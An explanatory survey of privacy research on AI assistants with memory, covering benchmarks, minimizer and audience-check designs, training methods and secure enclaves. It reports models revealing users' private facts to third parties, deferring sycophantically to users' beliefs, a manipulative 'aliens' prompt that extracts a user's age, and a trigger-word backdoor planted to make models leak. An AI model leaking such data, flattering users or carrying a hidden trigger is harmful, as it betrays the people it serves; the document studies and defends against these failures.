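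ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all keep notes, known as memories, from a user's past conversations. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which software adds these notes as plain text at the start of each new conversation. When Bob asks for a letter to his bank, notes about his health, debts and divorce may therefore all be in the context window. Bob is the data owner, and the bank is in the position of the questioner.

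### One fact, two recipients

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory of contextual integrity in 2004. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting. Five parameters describe the flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms of transmission. Possible terms include confidentiality, where the recipient won't pass the information on, and reciprocity, where the recipient will share the same kind of information in return.

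| Parameter | Message to the doctor | Message to the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Bob's assistant | Bob's assistant |
| Recipient | Bob's doctor | Bob's landlord |
| Subject | Bob | Bob |
| Type of information | high blood pressure | high blood pressure |
| Terms | in confidence, for treatment | none agreed |
| Proper? | yes | no |

If the doctor then tells Bob's employer, the fact and its subject are the same, but the doctor has broken the terms on which Bob shared it. Labelling the fact "private" or "public" would not capture these differences.

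The theory identifies what to look at but doesn't supply the norms, so anyone testing an assistant also has to decide which flows are proper.

### 147 facts and 46 tasks

ConfAIde, released in 2023, was an early test of this kind. It tested models on judging how sensitive information was, handling information shared among several people, and writing meeting summaries and action items. GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time. Tests from that period typically gave the model just one secret to protect.

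Niloofar Mireshghallah, the lead researcher on ConfAIde, later worked on a larger test at Meta called *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025). It uses ten invented people with an average of 147 facts each, covering areas such as health, money, housing and legal trouble. *CIMemories* pairs each person with about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. On average, a task needed 7 of the facts, while 84 were improper to share. The machine-learning conference ICLR published the paper in 2026.

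The models received all of a person's facts and wrote five versions of each message. The violation rate is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once in a task where revealing them was improper. Completeness is the share of needed facts that the model included.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
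| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

Some of the violations are hard to defend. A model asked to negotiate a lease told the landlord that the state nursing board had suspended the user's licence. In another message, a model told a bank's loan officer that the user had brought their weight down from 102 kg to 85 kg.

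Violations build up with use. GPT-5 had improperly revealed 0.1% of a user's facts after one task and 9.6% after 40 tasks, which is about 14 facts in 40 messages. When GPT-5 wrote five versions of each message, the share rose to 25%, because it revealed different facts in reply to identical requests. A user who finds no violations in one draft therefore can't assume that the next will have none.

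If a fact has a probability *p* of appearing in any one reply, the probability that it appears in at least one of *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average fact in this test was improper for about 26 tasks, which produced 130 replies. Over 130 replies, a 1% chance per reply gives a 73% chance that the fact appears at least once.

The models usually found the right area of a person's life but shared too much of it. For example, a model might send a student financial aid office the relevant finances along with sensitive details the office didn't need. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness rewards a model for sharing everything it has. When told to include only what was strictly required, GPT-5 committed fewer violations but also left out more of the needed facts. Larger Qwen models did better only up to a point. Letting a model reason before it wrote reduced violations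 with almost no drawback. Further training can lower the violation rate, as in *It Takes Two* (2026), or raise it, as in *Privacy Collapse* (2026).

These rates leave out leaks through hints, partial disclosures and a memory's hidden effects on wording, because the judge, another language model, counted a fact as leaked only if the message stated it in full.

### Memories in the wrong conversation

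Pulipaka and colleagues tested a related fault, in which a memory from one part of a user's life affects an answer about another. Only the user sees the answer, so nothing reaches an outsider, but an assistant with this fault could include the same memories in a letter to the bank. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the problem in messages to third parties, where a user's stored preferences may be inappropriate.

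PersistBench has 500 cases, each with a question and 4 to 16 memories. In 200 of them, some memories come from an unrelated area, and the median failure rate across 18 models was 53%. Another 200 ask for an objective answer when the memories include the user's beliefs or self-image. The median failure rate on these was about 97%, because the models deferred to the user. This deference could matter to an intermediary, since a letter that leans towards Bob's political views may reveal them without stating them.

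The last 100 cases test whether a model uses a memory when it should. GPT-5.2 brought in unrelated memories in only 4% of cases but failed to make full use of relevant ones in 23%. Gemini 3 Pro brought in unrelated memories in 60% of cases but failed to make full use of relevant ones in only 4%. Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well on both, at 18% and 2%.

Pulipaka and colleagues used a search to find cases that reliably made models fail, and counted a failure if any one of three replies went wrong, so the 53% is not an estimate of how often models fail in everyday use. The comparison between models is more reliable, because six human raters ranked eight of them in much the same order as the automated judge.

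### Secrets that no single session contains

Both of these tests start with a finished list of memories. Reviewing such a list one item at a time can miss a secret that appears only when several memories are combined. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with MemJoin, a benchmark of 288 invented cases.

In one example, a user asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment and, in another session, mentions the code used to book it. Later the user comes across a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. Each session is harmless alone, but together they show that the user will attend counselling at that clinic on that date. When the user asks for a packing list for the appointment, the assistant may mention all of this, although the list doesn't require it.

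A personal assistant combines the clues itself and may give the questioner the result, whereas a questioner who used a tracker on the salary database had to combine the totals themselves.

Yang and colleagues connected six memory systems to the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B. They counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three replies stated the whole secret. The disclosure rate was 5.9% to 13.9%, depending on the memory system, compared with 22.9% when the model read the complete history. Part of the reduction occurred because the memory systems lost details. With one system, the service, place and date all reached the model in only 60% of trials.

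Disclosure depended on the links between memories as well as their contents. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the names and labels that connected separate records, using only cases in which the service, place and date all remained visible. Disclosure fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with one memory system and from 16.4% to 7.7% with another. A filter that scanned the memories for the service, place and date would have found them before and after the change.

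They tried several defences on the same two systems. An instruction to protect privacy cut disclosure from 11.1% to 5.9% with one system but made no clear difference with the other. Masking personal details stopped the disclosures, but with one system it also cut the share of completed tasks from 20% to 5%. A separate model that edited the finished replies removed nearly all the disclosures without reducing completion. However, that model was told what each task permitted, which a real assistant's editor would have to work out.

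The results are preliminary. The cases are synthetic, and the main model completed at most about a fifth of the tasks. Language models graded the replies, and people did not systematically check the grades.

### Keeping the data away from the writer

An assistant can avoid many of these failures if its software keeps a memory out of the context window unless the task needs it. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early design of this kind to protect against questioners who lie about the situation. In the paper's example, an assistant is booking a restaurant table when the other party says that aliens have invaded and will attack Earth unless they learn the user's age. A model that has the age in its context window may decide that sharing it is now appropriate. Under this kind of attack, the share of private data protected by an assistant based on Gemini Ultra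 fell from 94% to 45%.

AirGapAgent divides the work between two models. Before the conversation starts, the first model, the minimizer, reads the user's request and the stored data. It checks each field, such as age, medications or phone number, and passes on only those the task requires. The second model talks to the outside party, such as a restaurant, and has access only to the fields the minimizer passed on.

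The restaurant's messages never reach the minimizer, so a story about aliens can't influence what it selects. An attacker can extract only what the minimizer passed on. Under the same attack, this design protected 97% of the private data. If the other side has a good reason to ask for more, as a doctor might, the assistant can ask the user for permission. The tests were simple, with 20 invented users, 26 fields for each and one question per conversation.

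Withholding data also prevents the subtler leaks through wording. Imagine two versions of Bob, one ill and one healthy, and suppose the minimizer passes on the same name, income and moving date for both. The second model then starts from identical text, so

Pr(letter | Bob is ill) = Pr(letter | Bob is healthy)

for every letter it could write. Even a perfect decoder would learn nothing about Bob's health from the letter. Fairoze and colleagues' decoder could detect the unmentioned books on adoption only because they were in the model's context window.

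This guarantee holds only if the selection doesn't depend on the secret. If the minimizer passes on "no health problems" for healthy tenants because it seems harmless, but leaves the field out for ill ones, a landlord who compares several letters can tell who is ill, as with the database that confirmed only clean criminal records. A minimizer can avoid this mistake by deciding from the field's name, without looking at its contents. It must also withhold related facts, since a calendar full of visits to a cancer clinic reveals almost as much as the diagnosis.

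### Checking who is listening

AirGapAgent relies on a language model to judge what a task needs. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) replaces that judgement with a record of who was present. Each memory is stored with its audience, the people who took part in the conversation where the assistant learned it. Before the model writes anything, software identifies the current viewers *V* and loads a memory with audience *A* only if every viewer belongs to that audience (*V* ⊆ *A*).

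Suppose Bob's assistant learns something in a group chat with Alice and Carol. It can use that memory later when it talks to Alice alone, but not in a group that includes Dave, who wasn't in the original chat. If the software can't determine who is reading, it loads only public memories. In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the context window. The rule guarantees this result if the software applies it correctly, so the test mainly checked whether the software did.

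*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), Liu's follow-up, extends the rule to summaries and other memories that combine several conversations. Such a memory is available only to people in the audience of every source conversation. Without this condition, a summary could carry what Alice said into a conversation with Dave.

Liu tested two versions of the system on 10,000 generated conversation histories. The two versions assembled 200,000 contexts, none of which contained a forbidden item. A standard system that chose memories only by relevance put forbidden items into 82% of its contexts. The audience check also helped the assistant find useful memories. On questions with many similar facts about other people, the five memories that Liu's versions retrieved included about 97% of the needed ones, compared with 67% for the standard system, which filled some of its five places with facts about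 the wrong person.

The rule suits group conversations better than letters. Bob tells his assistant most things in private, so he is their only audience. If he privately asks for a draft of a letter to his landlord, he is also the only viewer, so the software may load everything, including his diagnosis. A stricter system could count the landlord as a viewer, but it would then load nothing Bob had said in private, not even his salary, until he explicitly released it. Liu's follow-up design lets users release one memory to one audience at a time.

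The rule also depends only on who receives the information, not on its type or the terms on which it was shared. If the landlord was in the group chat where Bob mentioned his diagnosis, the rule allows the assistant to bring up the diagnosis during rent negotiations.

### When the selection is wrong

If a minimizer passes on too much, the extra facts end up in the model's context, and the model has to keep them secret itself. Even a small error rate matters because there are so many facts to withhold. An average CIMemories task has 84 facts that would be improper to share, so a minimizer that wrongly admitted 3% of them would pass on about two or three per task.

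Passing on too little can also do harm, for example if a restaurant doesn't learn about an allergy. Pulipaka and colleagues measured this trade-off with software that loads only memories similar in meaning to the question. At the strictest setting, failures from unrelated memories fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use relevant memories rose from 20% to 97%. When a language model chose the memories instead, failures from unrelated memories fell only to 31%, while failures to use relevant ones rose from 19% to 27%.

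A milder approach keeps every memory in the context window but groups them under headings such as health or work. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that this lowered the first kind of failure by an average of 8.8 percentage points without making the models worse at using relevant memories. The approach can fail when a memory is under the wrong heading or belongs under several. The model also still reads every memory, so there is no guarantee that irrelevant ones won't affect the wording of an answer.

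Audience checks have a different weakness: they depend on identifying the recipient correctly. If the software mistakes the landlord's email address for the doctor's, it will apply the rule correctly to the wrong person and load Bob's medical history.

### Who decides what is proper

All the percentages for proper and improper sharing depend on somebody's view of the norms, and people disagree about those norms. One tenant would never mention an illness to a landlord, while another would want to mention it to explain why the rent was late.

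GPT-5 produced the labels in CIMemories by playing three kinds of people described in well-known privacy surveys: one who distrusts organizations with personal data, one who weighs risks against benefits, and one who is mostly unconcerned. It labelled every combination of fact and task ten times in each role, and Mireshghallah and colleagues kept a label only when all the answers agreed. They also cite earlier findings that language models usually agree with people about what is private, or are more cautious.

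This is a good defence of the violations counted, since few people would want a loan officer to know their weight. But one model played all three roles, so its blind spots may affect all three judgements. GPT-5 was also tested against its own labels, which could have raised its score. Requiring unanimity left an average of 56 of the 147 facts in each task unlabelled, so the test doesn't show how assistants handle cases that people would disagree about.

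Bagdasarian and colleagues treat how to define privacy norms as an open problem. In their design, a user can give the assistant a general instruction, such as to share only a name and minimal information. This works for facts about the user but less well for facts about other people. If Bob's assistant knows that his sister is pregnant, that information is about her, so Bob's preferences don't settle whether the assistant may tell his employer.

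Asking Bob about every doubtful case would tire him, and with 56 unlabelled facts per task, he might soon start approving requests without reading them. Liu's rule avoids the dispute because it depends only on who was present, but for the same reason it can't account for a landlord's need to know Bob's salary.

Two of AirGapAgent's creators, Eugene Bagdasarian and Marco Gruteser, introduced a workshop report on these questions in October 2026. In Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, they group the open research directions into three levels: the system around the model, the model itself and the user. Almost a year earlier, Bagdasarian (2025) listed "How do we know what is appropriate and not?" as a future problem and asked who is right when several AI agents interact. That will matter if the landlord also has an assistant, with its own instructions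 about what a tenant should disclose. CPDP's *Contextual Integrity for AI Agents*, the page for a conference session hosted by a member of Google's team, adds the question of how to keep such systems consistent with "diverse cultural contexts".

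## Training models to disclose only what a task needs

Minimizers and audience checks keep facts out of the context window. Developers can instead train the letter-writing model to read Bob's whole file but leave out his diagnosis. That would help when no separate program can identify in advance which facts a task needs. But the diagnosis would then be in the context window every time, and only the model's training would prevent its disclosure.

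### Points for needed facts, penalties for the rest

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model by having it write several replies to the same request and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. GPT-4 generated the 729 tasks. In one, an assistant has to book a hotel room and has a list of facts about the guest. The hotel needs the name, dates and choice of room, but not the guest's insurance number or blood pressure medication. GPT-4 also labelled each fact as needed or forbidden and picked out keywords, which the model being trained doesn't see.

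If *A* is the set of needed keywords and *D* the set of forbidden ones, the reward for a reply is

*R* = (share of *A* in the reply) − (share of *D* in the reply).

Suppose there are three needed keywords and four forbidden ones. A reply with all three needed keywords and one forbidden one scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Revealing all seven keywords scores 0, as does revealing none. The model also has to reason about each fact before it replies, and a reply that doesn't follow the required format scores −1.

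*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that includes this work, reports the results for six small models. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters included every needed keyword and no forbidden one in 30% of test tasks before training and 48% afterwards. A Mistral model of the same size went from 25% to 73%.

Those test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so Lan and colleagues also used an independent benchmark, PrivacyLens. Its 493 scenarios are based on privacy norms from published work and crowdsourcing. In each one, the model receives a user's instruction and a record of what an agent has done so far, such as looking up emails, and must take the last step, such as sending a message. Automated judges decide whether that step reveals sensitive facts and rate its helpfulness from 0 to 3. A model can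 avoid leaks by doing nothing, so PrivacyLens also includes a leakage rate for helpful replies alone. For the Qwen model, this rate was 52% before training, 46% when it was instructed to reason about what was proper to share, and 34% after training. Its helpfulness stayed at about 2.

The gain may be smaller than that. *It Takes Two* repeated the training on the same Qwen model with a different judge, and leakage among helpful replies fell only from 49% to 43%.

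Lan calls the keyword reward "simple and auditable but coarse". If the forbidden keyword is "hypertension", a letter that mentions blood pressure tablets loses no points. The reward can also make a model leave out too much. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to compare pairs of agents' replies and comment on what each one leaked or omitted. The researchers then trained several small models and scored them with judges that could read these comments. Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with the keyword reward cut the share of its replies that leaked something from 75% to 43%, but raised the share that omitted something useful from 41% to 54%.

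Tamber and colleagues also tried a reward from a judge that could read people's comments on the same scenario. It gave 41% leaks and 49% omissions. Only 28% of the replies avoided both faults, compared with 26% for the keyword reward and 13% before training. That is a small advantage, and the training scenarios for the new reward also resembled the test more closely. GPT-5.5, with no extra training but an instruction to protect privacy, avoided both faults in 71% of its replies. (Tamber and colleagues chose scenarios in which models leak, so none of these figures shows how often it happens in everyday use.)

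Better labels can help only to a limited extent, because two people who judged the same reply agreed only 78% of the time on whether it leaked information.

Other researchers have changed the reward in different ways. *PrivAct* (2026) rewards helpfulness only if a judge finds no leak. *Contextual Candour* (2026) trains a model to give different amounts of detail to people in different roles and penalizes leaks through paraphrase. A nurse could then learn more about Bob than an employer could, if another part of the system has checked who is asking.

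### The reply without the forbidden facts

*It Takes Two* starts from a stricter target than a list of keywords. Let *T* be the task, *A* the facts it needs and *D* the other facts in the context, and let π(*y*) be the probability that the model writes the reply *y*. The ideal is that, for every possible reply,

π(*y* | *A*, *D*, *T*) = π(*y* | *A*, *T*).

The model should complete the task while writing as if it had seen only the permitted facts, so adding the forbidden facts *D* should not change the probability of any reply. A minimizer keeps *D* from affecting the reply by deleting it, but here the model has to do so with *D* in its context.

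The obvious way to train a model to do this is to run it with and without the forbidden facts and penalize any difference between its outputs. *It Takes Two* reports that this reduced leaks but also made the model omit facts the task needed. When a model books a hotel room, for example, removing the guest's medical notes doesn't teach it which of the remaining facts to include in the booking.

*It Takes Two* therefore proposes SelfCI, a method that uses two kinds of guidance. SelfCI takes the labelled tasks from Lan and colleagues and asks the model to explain each label. The model might write that the hotel needs the check-in date to make the reservation, but not the guest's prescription. Two copies of the model then serve as teachers. Both receive the whole task, including the forbidden facts, but one also receives the explanations of what to keep, and the other receives the explanations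 of what to drop.

The model in training, the student, receives neither set of explanations. It writes a reply, and at each word the software compares the student's probabilities for the next word with those of both teachers. Training then moves the student closer to the two teachers, whose own settings slowly follow the student's. The quantity to minimize is the average, over the student's own replies, of

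Σₜ [ λ · KL(π ‖ π_keep) + (1 − λ) · KL(π ‖ π_drop) ],

where *t* counts the words. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they match, and large when the student often picks words that the teacher would almost never pick. The weight λ is normally one half, so both teachers count equally.

If the teachers stay fixed, the best student gives each word a probability proportional to π_keep^λ · π_drop^(1−λ). This favours words that have a high probability under both teachers. Suppose a sentence to Bob's landlord could continue with "income", "illness" or "address". The first teacher gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the second gives them 50%, 1% and 49%. The student's target is then about 66%, 7% and 27%. A simple average of the teachers' probabilities would give "illness" more than 15%.

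The table compares SelfCI with the keyword reward on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training | Keyword reward | SelfCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with no forbidden keyword | 58% | 69% | 85% |
| Replies with every needed keyword | 66% | 63% | 64% |
| Replies that meet both conditions | 36% | 45% | 55% |
| PrivacyLens scenarios with a leak | 57% | 54% | 47% |
| CIMemories facts leaked after 48 tasks | about 26% | about 21% | under 5% |

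The CIMemories result is the most striking, because leaks on that test build up with every message. However, *It Takes Two* doesn't report how many of the needed facts the messages included, so part of the improvement could come from the model saying less overall. The same model still leaked in nearly half of the PrivacyLens scenarios, where it must pick the relevant facts out of a long record of an agent's work.

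SelfCI also doesn't train directly towards the ideal, since both teachers can see the forbidden facts. *It Takes Two* proves an upper limit on the student's distance from the ideal, but that limit includes the teachers' distance from it, which isn't guaranteed to be small. In the paper's measurements, the teachers did move closer to the ideal during training.

### An opponent who looks for the limit

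A message can make a tenant's maximum rent easy for a landlord to guess without stating it. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore scored replies by what the other side could work out. Their agents negotiate, make complaints or submit applications for users whose private information could be used against them. In one rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed its user's budget and constraints on the lease.

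During training, each reply goes to an opponent, another language model that hasn't seen the private file. The opponent lists the private facts it can infer and writes the other side's next message. A judge compares its list with the real facts and scores how well it recovered each one, from 0 to 1. The leakage *L* is the average of these scores, with weights from 1 to 3 for how harmful each fact would be. The judge also scores the usefulness of the reply, *U*, from 0 to 1, and the reward is

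*R* = *U* − 0.5*L*.

Suppose a tenant wants to hide their maximum rent (weight 3) and moving date (weight 1). The agent writes, "We could stretch to $1,900, but we hope for $1,700." The opponent recovers the maximum but not the date, so *L* is 3/4. If *U* is 0.67, the reward is about 0.30. If the agent instead cited the rents of similar flats, its reply could be just as useful and reveal neither secret, for a reward of 0.67.

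| Model | Leakage | Leakage after training | Usefulness | Usefulness after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Marin 8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | – | 65.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | – | 65.8% | – |

The trained Llama model leaked less than either of the much larger commercial models, though it had been trained on the same kinds of scenario and against the same opponent as in the test. Against a new opponent, Claude Haiku 4.5, the trained Qwen and Llama models kept more than 80% of their reduction in leakage.

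The opponent's guesses seem to help reduce leakage. When Huang and colleagues removed that step and had the judge compare each reply directly with the list of private facts, the trained Qwen model's leakage was 22.6 percentage points higher. The remaining leaks often occurred when an agent answered a reasonable question and then added a supporting fact nobody had asked for.

An agent could also hide a maximum rent by lying about it, and the reward has no term for honesty. Huang and colleagues checked 500 replies from each model before and after training and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of them. The rates were similar before and after, so the agents don't seem to have replaced disclosure with lies.

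The leakage figures depend on how hard the opponent tries. Huang and colleagues ran the same opponent at four levels of randomness, and the four runs together recovered 26% to 39% more facts than any single run. The opponent also didn't learn during training, so a landlord who had studied hundreds of the agent's earlier negotiations might notice patterns that it couldn't.

### Harmless training that makes models leak

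Further training can also make a model worse at judging what to share, even when the training data contains no privacy violations. *Privacy Collapse* showed this with 3,000 invented office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or finding a document. Each task had two equally effective replies. In one, the assistant asked permission before it looked through emails and files. In the other, it used whatever seemed relevant without asking, as a good personal assistant might.

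Models trained on the cautious replies barely changed. Training on the proactive replies reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice version of PrivacyLens by an average of 70% from its starting level, and by 98% for GPT-4o-mini. The worst results were far below what guessing would give, so the models had learned to choose the option that leaked rather than simply become confused. On CIMemories, the average fall was 15%.

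Real training data had a milder effect. The table shows the relative fall in PrivacyLens accuracy for two models.

| Training data | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about emotional situations | 20.4% | 24.3% |
| The same, with users' demographic details added | 22.1% | 33.3% |
| The same, with demographic and financial details | 24.2% | 28.5% |
| Customer support conversations | 18.9% | 17.1% |
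| Code that prints its internal variables for debugging | 18.8% | 20.2% |

School maths problems did no measurable harm, but when Huang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the same problems with reinforcement learning, its scores on their loyalty tests fell. The debugging code is the most surprising of the harmful collections, since it involves no people. *Privacy Collapse* suggests that all the harmful collections teach a model to treat everything in its context as available for use. That would explain why the code did harm, but it remains a hypothesis.

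Standard tests did not detect the damage. After training on the emotional or customer support conversations, models' scores changed by at most 2% on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out malicious tasks, and stayed the same or improved on a test of common sense. A company that relied on such tests would have approved the models. *Privacy Collapse* also trained models to leak more only when a request began with a certain trigger word. They behaved normally on requests without it, so even a privacy test can miss a deliberately planted fault.

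Simple repairs helped only partly. Removing the 10% of emotional conversations that looked most damaging, judged by their effect on the model's internal activity, reduced GPT-4o-mini's fall from 24.3% to 14.9%. Replacing half of the proactive office replies with cautious ones reduced its fall from 98% to 65%.

*Privacy Collapse* tested older models and only one kind of training, in which a model imitates example replies. None of the models had first been trained to disclose only what a task needs, so the paper does not show whether SelfCI's gains would survive later customer support training. An owner who adapts a model in any way has good reason to repeat the disclosure tests afterwards.

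### What a test of independence would compare

All these methods are scored mostly by checking replies for private facts. The opponent in *Loyal Agents* searches hardest, but it too judges replies without comparing them to what the same model would have written with a different secret. A model could pass all these tests while the length or tone of its letters still varied with Bob's health, as in the experiments where judges missed secrets that a trained decoder found. Training might even add such a signal, if a model learned to write more stiffly whenever the file contained something it shouldn't mention.

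To test for independence, one would make two copies of Bob's file that differ only in the forbidden fact, whether he is ill or healthy. The model would write many letters from each copy in response to the same request. A second model would train on some of the letters, labeled by copy, and then try to identify which copy each remaining letter came from. If the letters don't depend on Bob's health, the second model should be right about half the time.

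The test should also cover groups of letters, because small differences add up. A reader who is right 52% of the time about a single letter would be right about 90% of the time after taking a majority vote over 1,000 independent letters. If a reader does no better than chance, that doesn't prove independence, because a better reader might succeed. Holtzman and West used a two-choice test to compare stories in this way, but their guesser had no training on the model's habits. Fairoze and colleagues built decoders that had this training.

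Both copies must contain the same permitted facts. If Bob's income includes a sickness benefit, and the landlord is allowed to know where his income comes from, then the landlord can infer Bob's illness from the permitted answer. The test would not count that as a leak, and no training method could prevent it, so the owner would have to permit less disclosure to keep the illness private.

Anyone who can see the model's probabilities can make a more direct comparison. They take a letter the model wrote when Bob was ill and calculate how likely the model was to write that exact letter, and how likely it would have been if he were healthy. By Bayes' rule, the letter should multiply a well-informed reader's odds that Bob is ill by the ratio of the two probabilities. If each word is on average 1% more likely when he is ill, a 200-word letter multiplies the odds by 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7, which raises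 a 2% probability of illness to about 13%.

*It Takes Two* made a comparison of this kind by measuring how much the forbidden facts changed a model's next-word probabilities. SelfCI left the smallest difference of the methods compared. This is better evidence that the output is independent of those facts than any keyword count. But the test covered only one 7-billion-parameter model on tasks like those it was trained on, and small differences per word can add up to a large one over a whole letter.

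*Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (Lorup, 2026) shows why the choice of test matters. Lorup used one model as both a proposer, which writes private notes and then a public statement, and a verifier, which responds to the statement. In one version the verifier could see the notes, and in the other a mask hid them. Lorup first planted odd phrases in the notes and checked whether the verifier repeated them. It never did in either version, so this test couldn't distinguish the two.

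Lorup then replaced the proposer's notes with notes of the same length from another problem, kept the public statement the same, and measured how likely the verifier's original words still were. The lengths had to match because moving the later text can change the probabilities by itself. The verifier keeps private notes too, so Lorup also ran the test in reverse, swapping the verifier's notes and measuring the proposer's next words. Across both directions, the original notes had made the other role's words more likely in 54% of trials without the mask and 14% with it. With the mask, the rate was 25% from the proposer's notes to the verifier's words and 2% in reverse. The remaining influence came through the model's internal processing of the public statement, which still carried traces of the notes. When Lorup blocked that route too, the swap made no difference in any of 13,734 trials, which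 follows from the design because nothing then connected the swapped notes to the other role's words. A model that reads Bob's diagnosis always has such a connection, and training can only weaken it.

A full test would also have to cover the model's reasoning as well as the letter. Lan and colleagues' method makes the model discuss each fact before it writes, and SelfCI keeps that format. In one example from *It Takes Two*, a model wrote a correct email to update a patient's contact details, but its reasoning first went through the patient's prescriptions, insurance and trouble sleeping. *It Takes Two* scores only the final reply and assumes that the reasoning stays private. If the software logs that reasoning, the log contains the facts that the model learned to leave out of its reply.

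## Trusted model environments: a model sealed in secure hardware

The company that operates a model's machine can normally read Bob's file, the model's reasoning and the reply, however carefully developers train the model. Shumailov and colleagues wanted to prevent even the operator from reading them. Schneier called their proposal mostly science fiction in 2025, and Duddu and He built the first full implementation a year later.

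### A model in place of the discreet friend

In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind argued that a capable model could serve as a trusted third party under three conditions. The model must keep no state, so nothing from one session can reach another. The parties must set rules in advance for how information enters and leaves, and be able to verify that the system follows them. And the model must be good enough at the task and behave as everyone expects.

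To show what full compliance might look like, they imagine a chip with one openly available model built into its circuits. The parties X-ray the chip and compare the image with the blueprints. They put it in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, cut the power to erase its memory, and let it output only a number from 1 to 10.

Their more practical examples are tasks too open-ended for cryptography. Several research groups want to know whether their unpublished projects overlap. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data safely, but the company won't show its code. A landlord wants to know whether a business tenant has badly damaged the premises, and a model could judge this from camera recordings that the landlord never sees. In all three cases, the model is allowed to answer only yes or no.

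Limiting the answers doesn't make them correct. Shumailov and colleagues describe their guarantees as more heuristic, and therefore weaker, than those of cryptography, partly because nobody can translate a loosely worded question into an exact function. They also showed Gemini 1.5 Flash a thousand small random graphs and asked whether each colouring gave connected points different colours. When the model answered yes, it was right 83% of the time, but it identified only 14% of the correct colourings. It did better at writing a program to check them. Models have improved greatly since then, but ordinary code should still handle tasks like this, which have a definite answer.

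### How an enclave proves which program it runs

A secure enclave could meet some of these conditions today. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks all other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading it. Newer processors can protect a whole virtual machine this way, and Nvidia's H100 graphics chip can work inside the protected area, which makes it practical to run language models there. Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which this protection slowed models by less than 7%. One cryptographic alternative they cite takes about five minutes to generate each token with a 7-billion-parameter model.

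Alice can't look inside the enclave, so before she sends a document she needs evidence that it contains the program she agreed to. This evidence is called remote attestation. Alice sends the machine a nonce, a random number that she has never used before. The hardware computes a hash of the loaded program, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. It then signs both with a secret key that only the hardware can use:

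σ = Sign(Hash(program), nonce).

Alice checks the signature with the matching public key, compares the hash with one she has computed from the published program, and confirms that the nonce is hers. Without the nonce, the operator could run the right program on Monday, save the signed statement, and present it again on Tuesday while running a different program. If all three checks pass, she encrypts her document so that only the enclave can read it.

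This check works only if Alice has a published program to compare with, so, according to Shumailov and colleagues, enclaves largely restrict users to open models and open-source software. The check also still requires trusting somebody. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier prototype that runs a model in an enclave on Google's cloud. In that prototype, Google signs the statement rather than Intel, the chip's maker, and users must also trust Google's build service to link the running program to its published code.

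*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended attestation beyond the program to steps such as fine-tuning a model or holding a chat session, and measured an overhead of less than 11% for common operations. Alice could therefore ask for proof that a model had gone through an agreed kind of training.

### One question about a patient

In an example from Duddu and He, Alice has a document about a 54-year-old smoker with chest pain that comes with exertion, spreads to the left arm and stops with rest. A blood test shows slightly raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Bob wants to know whether the symptoms are consistent with stable angina. Suppose Alice is happy for him to know that, but has marked the smoking and the troponin result as sensitive.

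The first safeguard is in place before Alice sends anything. A model represents the text it reads as lists of numbers, called activations, and a hostile question works by pushing these towards values that make the model reveal a secret. Latent adversarial training skips the questions and changes the activations directly. For each training example, an optimizer looks for the small change that makes the model most likely to disclose the sensitive items, and training then adjusts the model so that it withholds them anyway. If *x* is the document, *q* the question, *h* the activations, δ the change and *r* its largest permitted size, the training minimizes the average of

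max over ‖δ‖ ≤ *r* of [ −log(1 − P(secret | *x*, *q*, *h* + δ)) ] + β · KL(new model ‖ original model).

The first term is the penalty for the worst change the optimizer can find. It is about 0.7 when the model would reveal the secret half the time and 4.6 when it would do so 99% of the time. The second term, weighted by β, keeps the model close to its original behaviour so that it stays useful for other tasks. Training changes only added parameters, equal to about 2% of the model.

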